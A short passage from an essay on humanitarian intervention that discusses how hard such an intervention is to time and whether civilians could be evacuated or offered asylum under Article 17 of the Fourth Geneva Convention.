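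The requirement of a reasonable prospect of success makes an intervention hard to time. It would be easiest before the defence was complete, when soldiers might still defect and workers could still strike, but at that stage the ruler might not have committed a crime serious enough to justify it. By the time he had, the defence might be complete.

An intervener could also try to get civilians out of the country. Article 17 of the Fourth Geneva Convention urges the two sides to agree locally on removing the sick, the old, children and mothers from besieged areas. A ruler who did not need his people's work might let many of them leave, especially if other countries paid him. He would refuse if he valued them as protection, and few governments would welcome millions of refugees. But offering asylum would kill nobody, and a government unwilling to offer it would struggle to claim that it was going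 to war for their sake.
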